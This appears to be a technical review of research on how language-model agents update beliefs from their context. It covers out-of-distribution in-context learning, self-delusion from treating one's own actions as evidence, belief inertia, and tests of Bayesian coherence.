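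The new functions in that experiment came from the same distribution as the old ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead left a whole region of functions out of training. They used linear functions of ten inputs. Each function's ten weights can be pictured as an arrow of length 1 in ten dimensions, so the tips of all the arrows form a sphere. The training functions came from a cap on this sphere, containing every arrow within a chosen angle of a fixed pole. The researchers trained twelve networks on caps from 15 degrees to 180 degrees (the whole sphere), with 50 examples per prompt, and tested them on functions at every distance from the pole. The function at the opposite pole gives the same answers as the one at the centre of the cap, with the signs reversed.

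Networks trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well only on functions inside the cap. Networks trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. When the outputs were noisy, the threshold was about 135 degrees.

A Bayesian predictor whose prior is confined to the cap couldn't do this. However many examples it gets, it can only settle on the arrow in the cap nearest to the true one. If the cap extends 120 degrees from its pole and the true arrow is 175 degrees from the pole, the nearest arrow in the cap is 55 degrees off. The average squared error is then 2 − 2 cos 55°, or about 0.85, only slightly better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. Goddard and colleagues point out that the transformers generalised because they had failed to match the optimal predictor for their training data.

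The angles make this result look stronger than it is, because most of the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. A cap of 120 degrees covers about 94% of the surface and a cap of 135 degrees about 99%, so the networks generalised fully only when training left out a small part of the space. But networks trained on a cap of 45 degrees, which covers less than 1% of the sphere, generalised partially. They did better outside the cap than chance would explain, and they also handled functions whose arrows were shorter than any in training.

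A narrow prior also has advantages. Inside their caps, the specialised networks needed fewer examples than ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, because training had already narrowed the range of likely answers. In a further 480 training runs, Goddard and colleagues varied the width of the cap and the number of functions. Some networks learned only the functions in their training data, some generalised within the cap, and some generalised to the whole sphere. So training on many similar tasks isn't enough for broad generalisation. Practising on a million chests whose keys all work 80% of the time does little to teach an agent that keys can work at other rates.

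*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) reports that the shape of the task distribution also matters. A *heavy-tailed* distribution gives extreme tasks more probability than a bell curve does. A task ten units from the centre has a density of about 10<sup>−22</sup> under the standard bell curve, but 0.0003 under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. A predictor with the heavy-tailed prior therefore needs much less evidence to infer the extreme task. However, when training data is scarce, networks generalise worse if that data is heavy-tailed.

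### General rules that appear first and then fade

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes both memorising the training tasks and generalising beyond them as Bayesian. A memorising predictor has a prior over the tasks in the training data. A generalising predictor has a prior over the wider distribution from which the researchers drew those tasks. The learning that Raventós and colleagues called non-Bayesian is therefore Bayesian under the wider prior. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression, classification and predicting draws from urns of balls, and measured which predictor each network's forecasts were closer to. Adding training tasks moved the networks from memorising to generalising. With an intermediate number of tasks, longer training moved them back towards memorising.

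The proposed explanation is a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks, but a long list of tasks is more complex than one rule that covers them all, and the theory assumes that networks favour simple solutions. It therefore predicts that a network will memorise only after enough training for the accumulated advantage in loss to outweigh the extra complexity. A formula based on this theory, with three fitted parameters, predicted the networks' forecasts almost perfectly without access to their weights.

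Between the two regimes, the formula describes a network's forecast as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weights depend on training and don't change as the prompt grows. Such an average can be incoherent even when both predictors are coherent. If the choosing and counting networks have equal weight at the stiff lock, the forecast is 0.46 after five successes in fifty tries and still 0.45 after fifty in five hundred. No single prior over success rates would produce these forecasts. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two priors would by then have abandoned the two-world prior, because it makes such a record extremely improbable.

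Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive when each strategy should appear for a simple kind of artificial document. A topic is a list of probabilities for $K$ words, and each document consists of $T$ words drawn independently from one of $D$ topics. A specialised predictor works out which of the $D$ topics it is reading. A general predictor uses only the counts in the document, and gives a word that has appeared $c$ times among the first $t$ words the probability

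$$\frac{c + 1}{t + K}.$$

With two words, "success" and "failure", this is the counting rule for the stiff lock.

To specialise, a network has to estimate $D(K-1)$ probabilities from $N$ training documents. Even a learner that uses the corpus perfectly will on average fall short of the finished specialised predictor by about

$$\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}$$

nats per word. The general rule needs only about $K^2$ numbers, however many topics there are. If there are many topics, a network can therefore learn the general rule from far fewer documents, and it changes over to the specialised predictor once the number of words in the corpus, $NT$, passes roughly $DK$. With 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 words, this happens at around 128 documents. With ten times as many documents, the shortfall is only 0.05 nats per word.

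Small transformers followed these predictions closely, although the theory has no fitted parameters. As the corpus grew, their loss on new topics fell and then rose. With 64 words and only 32 topics, a network ended up predicting new topics worse than if it had given every word the same probability.

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general strategy will inevitably fade as the corpus grows, unless something limits the size of the network or the length of its training. This may not apply to large language models. The corpus in their study grows while its list of topics stays fixed, whereas new documents on the internet also bring new subjects and authors, so the amount of text per task may never become large enough for the strategy to fade. For tasks that recur millions of times, such as calls to a popular programming library, further training seems more likely to make a model rely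 on the versions it already knows.

### An unfamiliar instruction with informative examples

An agent may know how to do a task and not recognise the words that someone uses for it. Tong and colleagues work out when examples can make up for this. They call an instruction *unsupported* for a task if training never paired the two, as with "revert" for drafting a reply. Their theorem covers a prompt with $N$ worked examples and one unsupported instruction, which can appear once or can head every example. If $t^*$ is the intended task, $z$ the prompt, $x$ the new input and $y$ the answer, then for large enough $N$

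$$\big|\bar p(y \mid z) - p(y \mid x, t^*)\big| \le \beta e^{-\alpha N},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive and don't depend on $N$. The bar marks a Bayesian predictor that the theorists have extended with definite scores for the unsupported instruction. The error shrinks exponentially because the instruction counts as evidence only once, while every example adds more. Suppose the instruction favours a wrong task by 1,000 to 1 and each example favours the right one by 3 to 1. The odds on the right task are then $3^N$ to 1,000. They are better than even after seven examples, and after ten they are 59 to 1.

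The argument depends heavily on the extension. Without it, an instruction that never occurs with the right task in training has probability zero under that task, and no number of examples could outweigh that. The extended predictor replaces this zero with a finite score, which the training data don't determine. For a real network, the bound has an extra term for the difference between the network and the extended predictor. More examples lead to the right answer only if this term is small. Tong and colleagues measured the difference in small transformers and found that it was small only for instructions close to familiar ones.

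The guarantee no longer holds if each example comes with a different unfamiliar instruction. Suppose each example favours the right task by 3 to 1. If each new instruction favours the wrong task by 2 to 1, the odds on the right task still grow by a factor of 1.5 per example. If each instruction favours the wrong task by 3 to 1, the two effects cancel, and a hundred examples are no better than one. Occasional typos in a familiar template do less harm, because their total effect can grow more slowly than the evidence from the examples.

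Tong and colleagues compared consistent and varying labels in Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight language model. The prompts contained between 1 and 50 additions. In one version, a multiplication sign replaced every plus sign. In another, a randomly chosen multiplication, division or subtraction sign replaced each plus sign. With the consistent wrong sign, the probabilities of the correct digits stabilized as the number of examples grew. With varying signs, they still fluctuated in prompts with many examples. This is weak support for the theory, because the test used a single question and nobody knows how often the model's training data contained additions with the wrong sign.

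The rate $\alpha$ depends on how well the examples distinguish the intended task from other tasks. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", while "Australia → Sydney" fits only the second. Tong and colleagues asked the same model to name the sport associated with a country. It was right 60% of the time when given eight examples that clearly indicated the intended rule, but only 20% of the time when the eight examples were ambiguous.

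### A task with a prior of zero

Examples can't help a Bayesian predictor if the task itself has a prior of zero, because the predictor can only mix the answers of tasks it knows. But an agent can often carry out a task that it doesn't know by splitting it into steps that it does know. Tong and colleagues show that the error of such a plan is at most the sum of the errors of its steps,

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N} + \varepsilon_k\right],$$

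where $K$ is now the number of steps, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the network's departure from the Bayesian predictor at step $k$. Twenty steps with an error of 1% each could give a total error of up to 20%, and one bad step can spoil the whole plan.

Researchers trained Llama3.2-3B, a small language model, further on six-digit addition, then tested it on the unfamiliar task of adding seven-digit numbers. One plan used only operations the model had practised, such as six-digit addition and multiplication by ten, and the model gave fairly steady probabilities for the correct results across its steps. Another plan required intermediate seven-digit additions, and following it worked less well than asking the model for the answer directly.

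An agent could handle the stiff lock in the same way. Counting successes, counting tries and dividing one by the other are familiar operations, so it could write down an estimate near 0.1 even if its direct forecast for the key stayed at 0.8. The theorem doesn't cover finding the plan, which is the hard part. It also assumes that each step starts with a clean prompt containing only the examples for that step, whereas an ordinary agent's prompt contains its whole history.

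Only the Bayesian predictor with a zero prior needs familiar steps. The transformers trained on wide caps had not become that predictor, so they solved functions outside their training support directly.

### When a familiar rule stops working

The ideal belief is known exactly in the chest game of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, so we can see how reinforcement learning changes an agent's response to a broken rule. In the table, "the better choice" means the tool more likely to work if only one try remains.

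| How often the rule changes | Failures so far | Ideal belief that it has changed | Hammer, before reinforcement learning | Hammer, after | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Reinforcement learning moved the networks' probabilities away from the ideal beliefs and towards the better choice. This closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the original networks and the best possible policy.

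All of these situations were within the training support. Even with a 5% chance of a change, each corpus contained about 900,000 examples of changed worlds. A harder test used the corpora in which most players switched too late. When players chose the hammer in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 21 of 30 reinforcement learning runs learned to switch. When they chose it in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs did. Reinforcement learning can only reward actions that the agent tries, and in these runs it mostly rewarded the key, which cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch.

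Agents that learned to switch tools after a failure usually learned to do so for every kind of obstacle in the test. The agent learned to switch for all nine kinds in 53 of 210 runs, for only some in 19, and for none in 138. In one run, the agent never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. A rule for responding to failure therefore extended to obstacles on which the agent had never practised it, although each of those obstacles had the same structure, with a usual tool and one alternative.

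Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also gave single decisions from the game to OLMo-3-7B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. They told it that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. After one failure, the final version of the model switched tools 95% of the time when its prior for the usual tool was weak and 74% when it was strong. It should switch less often with a stronger prior, which takes more evidence to overturn, but both rates look too high. At that failure rate, a single failure makes switching the better bet only if the agent already thought a change was at least 14% likely. The model's actual prior is unknown, so this doesn't prove that it updated wrongly.

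### Observations that have too little effect

A language-model agent can also fail to update when an observation is unambiguous. In *ALFWorld*, a text simulation of household chores, an agent may see a knife on a table and then set off to look for a knife. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, collected 100 such cases from agents trained on demonstrations or by reinforcement learning. At three points, they asked the model a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact and compared its scores for "yes" and "no", correcting for any general bias towards one answer. Before the agent acted, the model was close to neutral. Once the action was in the history, but before its result, the model leaned strongly towards the wrong answer. The result then moved it slightly towards the right answer, but it still favoured the wrong one. When the researchers added a correct description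 of the situation to the prompt, the model's answers became correct and the agents completed more of the tasks.

Wang, Leong and colleagues call this *belief inertia*. They chose the 100 cases because the agent had ignored an observation, so the cases don't show how often this happens. But in a separate count on ALFWorld, ignored observations were a predominant kind of failure in unsuccessful runs, among both prompted and trained agents. The problem isn't limited to novel states, since the agents in the 100 cases had trained on household chores. The observation was part of the history, so the model had conditionalised on it as a string, but its answer about the knife barely changed.

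The paper's remedy is to have the agent write down what it expects, compare this with what it observes, and then revise a written summary of its beliefs. This raised the success rate of a three-billion-parameter model, trained by reinforcement learning, from 70.8% to 79.1% on household tasks that its training did not include. DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger model that was only prompted, scored 49.8% with this method and 47.6% with a standard one. According to the paper's formulas, the new observation is already in the prompt when the model writes its "expectation", so part of the benefit may come simply from restating the observation.

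### Keeping the rules outside the network

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) moves much of the updating out of the network. Its program stores claims of the form "if condition C holds, action A produces result Y" while the language model's weights stay fixed. When a result is surprising, the program proposes a new claim and sometimes runs an experiment. The agent can use the claim only after independent tests in several episodes and with different objects have supported it. When there are counterexamples, the program narrows, suspends or removes the claim.

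In one test, the agent has to get through a locked door and lift a box on the other side. The room has three keys. Only the blue key works in the first 20 episodes, and only the green key works in the next 20, but the agent isn't told about the change. The red key, which matches the door, never works. Some versions have further surprises. The table gives the percentage of episodes each program solved before and after the switch, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. WorldEvolver is an earlier program that stores past events and facts.

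| Version of the game | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box lifts only if the door is shut and the agent's hands are empty | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 62, then 95 |
| The door opens only on a second, empty-handed attempt | 2, then 0 | 7, then 17 | 78, then 82 |
| Milder version for comparison | 48, then 50 | 20, then 27 | 83, then 78 |

The researchers had used the first two versions during development. On three new series of episodes, EvoBelief solved 69.6% and the program without learned rules solved 1.3%. When the researchers scrambled the names of all the colours and rooms, the figures were 80.8% and 7.1%, so EvoBelief had not relied on what the names suggest. But the program without learned rules starts each episode with no record of earlier ones. Its low scores show the value of keeping evidence, but they are weak evidence of how well the same model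 would update if its history contained all 40 episodes.

EvoBelief doesn't follow Bayes' rule either. A claim has no influence on the agent until it passes a fixed number of tests, and then it has full influence. This works well when an action always has the same effect. But a working key fails to open the chest one time in five, so a program that treats each failure as a counterexample could discard a true rule. Wang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that random effects would require statistical tests instead of fixed counts.

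### Success in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that come without rules or a stated goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent must explore, model how the game works, infer the goal and plan. The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026, and the foundation's revised figure for the best of them was 0.50%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games.

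Later scores are higher still. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a December news report, gives 72.56% for the winner of the foundation's open competition. It also reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, but only with an adapter for OpenAI's models, so this figure isn't comparable with the 62.7%.

The harness determines what the history contains. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old context instead of cutting it off. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings, though no frontier model on the leaderboard had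 got past the first. An agent that would have updated well on its evidence can therefore score low because it has lost that evidence. GPT-6 Astra's harness let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep.

It is also hard to say how unfamiliar the games still are. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that developers' training data came to target earlier benchmarks in the series, which made good scores less informative. Private test games keep the exact levels out of training, but developers can still train on thousands of similar games.

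Even if the games were entirely new, a high score wouldn't show that an agent updates coherently. The benchmark records actions, not probabilities, and agents with very different probabilities can act alike. In a game where each button always does the same thing, an agent can try each one once and write down the result, without having to weigh one piece of evidence against another. Its forecasts for untried buttons could contradict one another, and it might still finish in as few moves as a person.

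## Acting on beliefs, and treating one's own actions as evidence

An agent's history includes its own outputs, so its forecasts depend partly on what it has done. The people in its training text often acted on knowledge that they didn't write down, so their actions were evidence about the world. A reader who learns that someone walked straight to the left-hand drawer to get their keys can guess that the keys were there. An agent's own choice of that drawer gives it no new evidence about the keys, because the agent knew only its history when it chose. But a model that has learned to predict people well may treat its own choice as evidence too.

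### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with a small game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with each arrangement equally likely. An expert knows which box contains the prize and opens that box. The training records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Half of the records therefore read "left, prize" and half "right, prize".

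A model trained on these records predicts the expert perfectly. It gives "left" a probability of 0.5, and once the expert has opened the left box, it gives a prize a probability of 1. Suppose the model then plays the game itself and samples "left" from its forecast. The program adds this choice to the history, which now looks just like the start of an expert's game. The model therefore gives a prize a probability of 1 again, although the real chance is 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

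The remedy is to distinguish *conditioning* on an action from *intervening*. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a lawn sprinkler. Seeing that a sprinkler is on is evidence about the season, because the season affects when people use sprinklers. Turning it on yourself is not. Write $\theta$ for the location of the prize, $a$ for the choice of box, $o$ for what is inside, and $\text{do}(a)$ for an action that the agent itself has chosen. Then

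$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The formulas differ only in the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, the expert's probability of choosing $a$ when the truth is $\theta$. This factor belongs in the calculation when the expert acts, but not when the agent does.

| What has happened | Probability of "prize on the left", conditioning | Probability of "prize on the left", intervening |
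|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The agent has chosen the left box | 1 | 0.5 |
| The left box contains the prize | 1 | 1 |
| The left box contains the frog | 0/0 | 0 |

The last row is a null event because no expert ever finds a frog, so one ordinary choice can take the agent outside its training support. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention can still update there, and concludes that the prize is on the right.

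The error can even make an agent more confident in a choice after it fails. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses among five levers. The best lever wins 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the training records pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the agent pulls lever 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely if another lever is the best, so the probability that lever 3 is the best should fall from 0.2 to 0.077. But an expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it is the best. An agent that treats its own pull as an expert's therefore doubles the odds of lever 3 against each of the others, raising the probability that lever 3 is the best to 0.333.

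Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds for each kind of agent. In one run, the agent that conditioned on its own pulls chose the same wrong lever 19 times and won five times. It also favoured a wrong lever in another run. The agent that treated its pulls as interventions explored more, and in every run it chose the best lever in at least four of the last five rounds.

### When the difference disappears

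Conditioning and intervening agree if $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$ that the agent still considers possible. This happens when the task is already clear from the history, for instance because someone has told the agent where the prize is. It also happens when the people in the training data knew no more than the history contains. The scripted players at the chest chose their tools by counting failures, so their choices carried no extra information about the lock. A network trained on their games can safely condition on its own moves, at least when inferring facts about the lock.

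Writers of ordinary text usually know things that they leave out. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then appears in the text history as if written by someone who had checked, and the model may go on to defend it.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, because expert games never contain frogs. Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching* instead. The agent opens a box, the environment shows what is inside, and the expert then reveals which box they would have opened. The training loss depends on the probability the agent gave to the expert's choice, while the agent's own choice stays in the history. Since the agent's choice doesn't depend on where the prize is, the network learns not to treat it as evidence of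 the prize's location.

The method needs an expert who is present and knows the hidden facts. Recordings can't replace the expert. If a recording begins with "right" and the agent opens the left box, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that begins with "left" doesn't help, because it comes from a different game, in which the prize was on the left.

Douglas and colleagues show that a model doesn't need the expert if it trains further on its own games, with their real outcomes. They built a padlock game with 15 switches. Ten digits of the code were always the same, five changed from game to game, and the experts in the training data knew them all. The model learned to expect the padlock to open as soon as a player had set the last five switches. Retraining the model on its own games reduced the error in this expectation, measured as a Kullback–Leibler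 divergence, from 1.39 to 0.18. The model solved the padlock about as often as before (16.3% before and 17.1% after), so retraining mainly corrected its expectations.

Training must include real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text simply goes back into its training corpus, retraining will confirm the model's delusions. A chat format that labels each speaker lets a network identify its own words, but the network must still learn to treat them differently by training on cases in which they turned out to be wrong.

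### A wrong forecast of one's own later moves

The hidden fact can also be about the player. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which the agent plays a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Suppose a model trains on players who choose at random. After a first diamond, these players win only a quarter of the time, because they must happen to play two more. After a first heart they win half the time. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond is therefore

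$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

A common way to turn a predictor into an agent is to tell it that the game ends in victory and then sample its moves. This agent starts with a heart two times in three. When it starts with a diamond, it always plays two more, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues that way. It wins two thirds of its games, but would win all of them if it always started with a diamond.

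Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. In the card game, the model treats a first diamond as the move of a player who will probably spoil the game later. They call the failure with the boxes *auto-suggestive delusion*, because the model draws a false conclusion about a hidden state of the world from its own action.

This is a failure of dynamic consistency, but a different one from that of the agent that planned to use the hammer and then turned the key again. The card-playing agent would carry out the best plan perfectly from the second round on, but it usually rejects that plan in the first. A heart is the better opening only for someone who will then play at random, and this agent won't. Hammond's potential addict, if sophisticated, refuses to start because he correctly foresees that he won't stop, whereas the card-playing agent rejects the best plan because it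 wrongly predicts its own later play. Its probabilities still obey Bayes' rule, and they describe the winners in the training data exactly.

For that reason, neither a larger model nor more games by random players would change the one-third figure. Training on games by skilled players would change it, and so would training on the agent's own games. If the model retrains on the games it wins, the odds of starting with a diamond double each time, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1 and 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that this procedure leads to an optimal policy in any finite game of this type if every move has a positive probability at the start. In practice, a very rare move may never occur in the sample, which is why some networks at the chest failed to learn to use the hammer.

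Douglas and colleagues also tested the procedure on noughts and crosses. Two rounds of retraining raised a small model's average score when it moved first from 0.71 to 0.83 (a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5). Their measure of incoherence didn't fall (4.48 before, 4.63 after), but the theorem guarantees a fall only in the limit. They think that training assistants on their own outputs, as developers also do, may reduce both failures, but they did not test large language models.

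### Mistakes as evidence about the writer

A history full of mistakes is evidence that its writer makes mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as more words arrived. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a new total as correct if it followed from the previous one, so an earlier error did not automatically make later answers wrong. Accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as the share of errors rose. Larger models were no less susceptible, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected.

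An earlier arithmetic mistake isn't evidence about what 14 plus 23 is, so it shouldn't change the forecast of the next total. But for a model predicting text by writers of varying reliability, earlier mistakes are evidence that more will follow. (An agent that continues another agent's transcript may similarly pick up the other agent's goals.) In this experiment, the mistakes weren't even evidence about the model, because the researchers had inserted them.

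Reasoning doesn't always solve the problem. *Contextual Drag* (2026) put wrong drafts in models' prompts and examined cases where the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Even then, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, did much worse with the draft than without it on a puzzle that requires making 24 from four numbers. Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than without the draft. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that when multiple-choice histories contained wrong answers, more than 75% of models' incorrect choices repeated one of them. The models also became more confident. The researchers had picked some of those wrong answers at random, so the models were not just returning to mistakes they already favoured.

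### Whether choices follow beliefs

An agent that draws the right conclusions from its history may still not act on them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studies this in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b using three kinds of game. In the simplest, the model and an opponent each choose A or B, and the model has to infer from past rounds how often the opponent plays each. Another is a version of poker in which three players bet on private cards. In the third, The Chameleon, one player doesn't know a secret word and tries to hide that from the others, who do.

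The researchers asked the models what they believed about the hidden facts. They also trained *probes*, simple formulas that estimate a hidden fact from a network's internal activity just before it chooses an action. The probes' estimates, or "internal beliefs", were more accurate than the stated beliefs in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers had to use a weaker method. Because a probe is trained on the correct answers, its success shows that the information is available in the network but doesn't show that the network uses it. Formulas of the same kind, applied directly to the record of play, did almost as well as the probes on the opponent's habits, which take little more than counting to estimate. They performed near chance on facts that required more calculation, so for those facts the probes were using information that the network had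 computed.

The models formed less accurate beliefs from their observations as the inference grew more complicated. When the larger models had to decide which of two types of opponent they faced, their internal beliefs were right more than 75% of the time if each type had one fixed habit, but less than 65% of the time if each type had different habits in "blue" and "red" rounds.

Agreement with Bayes' rule also weakened over time. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 80% of the time and the other 40%. Each A should double the odds that the opponent is the first type, whether it comes in round 2 or round 15. Sobotka and colleagues compared the changes in the models' log odds with those that Bayes' rule requires, using a correlation called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. In the early rounds, the models' internal beliefs agreed with Bayes' rule much better than their stated beliefs did.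 But the agreement for internal beliefs fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the A-or-B game and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama's updates in the A-or-B game were about the right size at first and later became too small. The histories were only a few lines long, so prompt length can't be the main reason for the decline.

The link from belief to action was weak from the start. In the A-or-B game, Llama's play achieved 34% of the possible improvement over random choice. Choosing the best reply to its internal beliefs would have achieved 96% of the remaining improvement. Across the three models, the best reply to internal beliefs scored higher than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. That figure overstates the problem, because the researchers scored the model's whole mixture of A and B, and any mixture scores lower than the better action alone. But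 the conclusion was the same when they counted only the model's most probable action.

Some of these errors can't have come from beliefs about the opponent. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, so in about half of the games one action was better whatever the opponent did. One cause was a preference for the letter A. When A was the best reply, the models often gave it a probability above 0.9, but they gave B a much lower probability when B was the best reply. The preference followed the letter when the researchers changed the labels.

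To test whether the internal beliefs affected choices, the researchers shifted the models' internal activity in the direction that a probe associated with a different belief. In the A-or-B game, this moved choices towards those that fitted the new belief in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. Writing the beliefs into the prompt affected choices much more, but didn't consistently improve payoffs. In GPT-5.4 mini, a more recent OpenAI model, the gap between stated beliefs and actions largely disappeared in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

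Reasoning before acting seems to help agents act on their beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had gpt-oss-20b find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The *belief-action gap* is the difference in value between the best action under those beliefs and the action the model took. It averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. On positions left out of the probes' training, the figures were 0.316 and 0.199. The estimates of the model's position became less precise as it reasoned, so sharper beliefs don't explain the improvement.

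The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because part of it may reflect a poor estimate of what the model was trying to do. The inferred values predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Three individual failures are easier to interpret. In each, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

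### Learning differently from one's own choices

An earlier study, *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024), found that the wording of a history can change how much a model learns from an outcome. The study had Claude-1.2, an early Anthropic model, choose between slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing, then fitted a simple learning rule to its choices. After each result, the rule moves a machine's estimated value part of the way towards what the machine just paid. The best fit moved it 86% of the way after a better result than expected and 8% after a worse one. An estimate of 25 cents would therefore rise to 46.5 cents after a win but fall only to 23 after a loss.

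In another version, the asymmetry disappeared for results from machines that "someone else played". When the prompt also showed what the machine it hadn't chosen would have paid, the model learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones. Neither difference follows from Bayes' rule if the only unknown is how often each machine pays.

Self-delusion could produce some of this asymmetry, because an agent that takes its own choice as a sign of quality will discount a loss. But Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern in small transformers they had trained with reinforcement learning on such games, and those agents earned more than Claude or people did. The asymmetry may therefore be a good strategy for these tasks. The learning rates also describe choices rather than beliefs, so an agent that is slow to abandon a machine could produce the same pattern even if it updated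 its beliefs equally after gains and losses.

### What novelty should make worse

Self-delusion should grow in unfamiliar situations, because clear observations keep it in check. With the five levers, the expert's habits favour the agent's own choice by 6 to 1, and a failure counts against it by 3 to 1. If the best lever paid 95% of the time and the others 5%, a failure would count against it by 19 to 1, and the agent would soon correct itself. In a strange environment, the agent may not know what an error message implies. The message is then almost no evidence either way, so the agent's own choice is still favoured by about 6 to 1. Its wrong guesses also lead to histories that competent people rarely produced.

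Predictor-policy incoherence can occur on tasks that are entirely familiar to the model, such as the card game. But the usual remedy is to train the agent on its own actions, and it has had no such training on a new task. Training on very similar tasks can be enough, as it was for some obstacles in the chest game, but it is uncertain whether training on less similar tasks would help. A new task can also increase the effect of past mistakes by causing the agent to make more of them.

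The preference for the letter A and the walks into walls are different, because they occurred in simple games whose rules were in the prompt. These experiments give no evidence that unfamiliarity caused them, or that an agent would avoid them on familiar tasks. Bayesian agreement declined as the number of rounds increased, although the rules stayed the same.

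## Tests of Bayesian coherence in language models

If a coin lands heads 15 times in 50 flips, a forecast of 0.31 for heads on the next flip fits a prior on which every bias is equally likely, while a forecast of 0.45 fits a strong prior belief that coins are nearly fair. Since some prior will justify almost any single forecast, researchers who don't know a model's prior have to compare several of its forecasts with one another.

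### Exchangeable data and the martingale property

Data are *exchangeable* if their joint probability doesn't depend on the order the items arrive in. For flips of one coin, "heads, heads, tails" is as probable as "tails, heads, heads". Bruno de Finetti proved that if a forecaster's probabilities for an endless series of flips are exchangeable, they are the same as those of someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, has some prior over that bias, and updates by Bayes' rule. The converse is also true.

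Exchangeable forecasts have the *martingale property*, which means that the expected value of tomorrow's forecast equals today's forecast. With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, the forecast after 15 heads in 50 flips is (15 + 1)/(50 + 2), or 16/52. It rises to 17/53 if the next flip is heads and falls to 16/53 if it is tails. The average of these, weighted by how probable each result is, equals the original forecast:

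$$\frac{16}{52}\cdot\frac{17}{53} + \frac{36}{52}\cdot\frac{16}{53} = \frac{16\,(17+36)}{52\cdot 53} = \frac{16}{52}.$$

Suppose a model's probability of heads instead moves from 0.308 to 0.35 after heads and to 0.31 after tails. The forecast rises whichever way the coin lands, and its average, weighted by the model's initial probabilities, is 0.322. No Bayesian model of exchangeable data behaves like this, whatever its prior.

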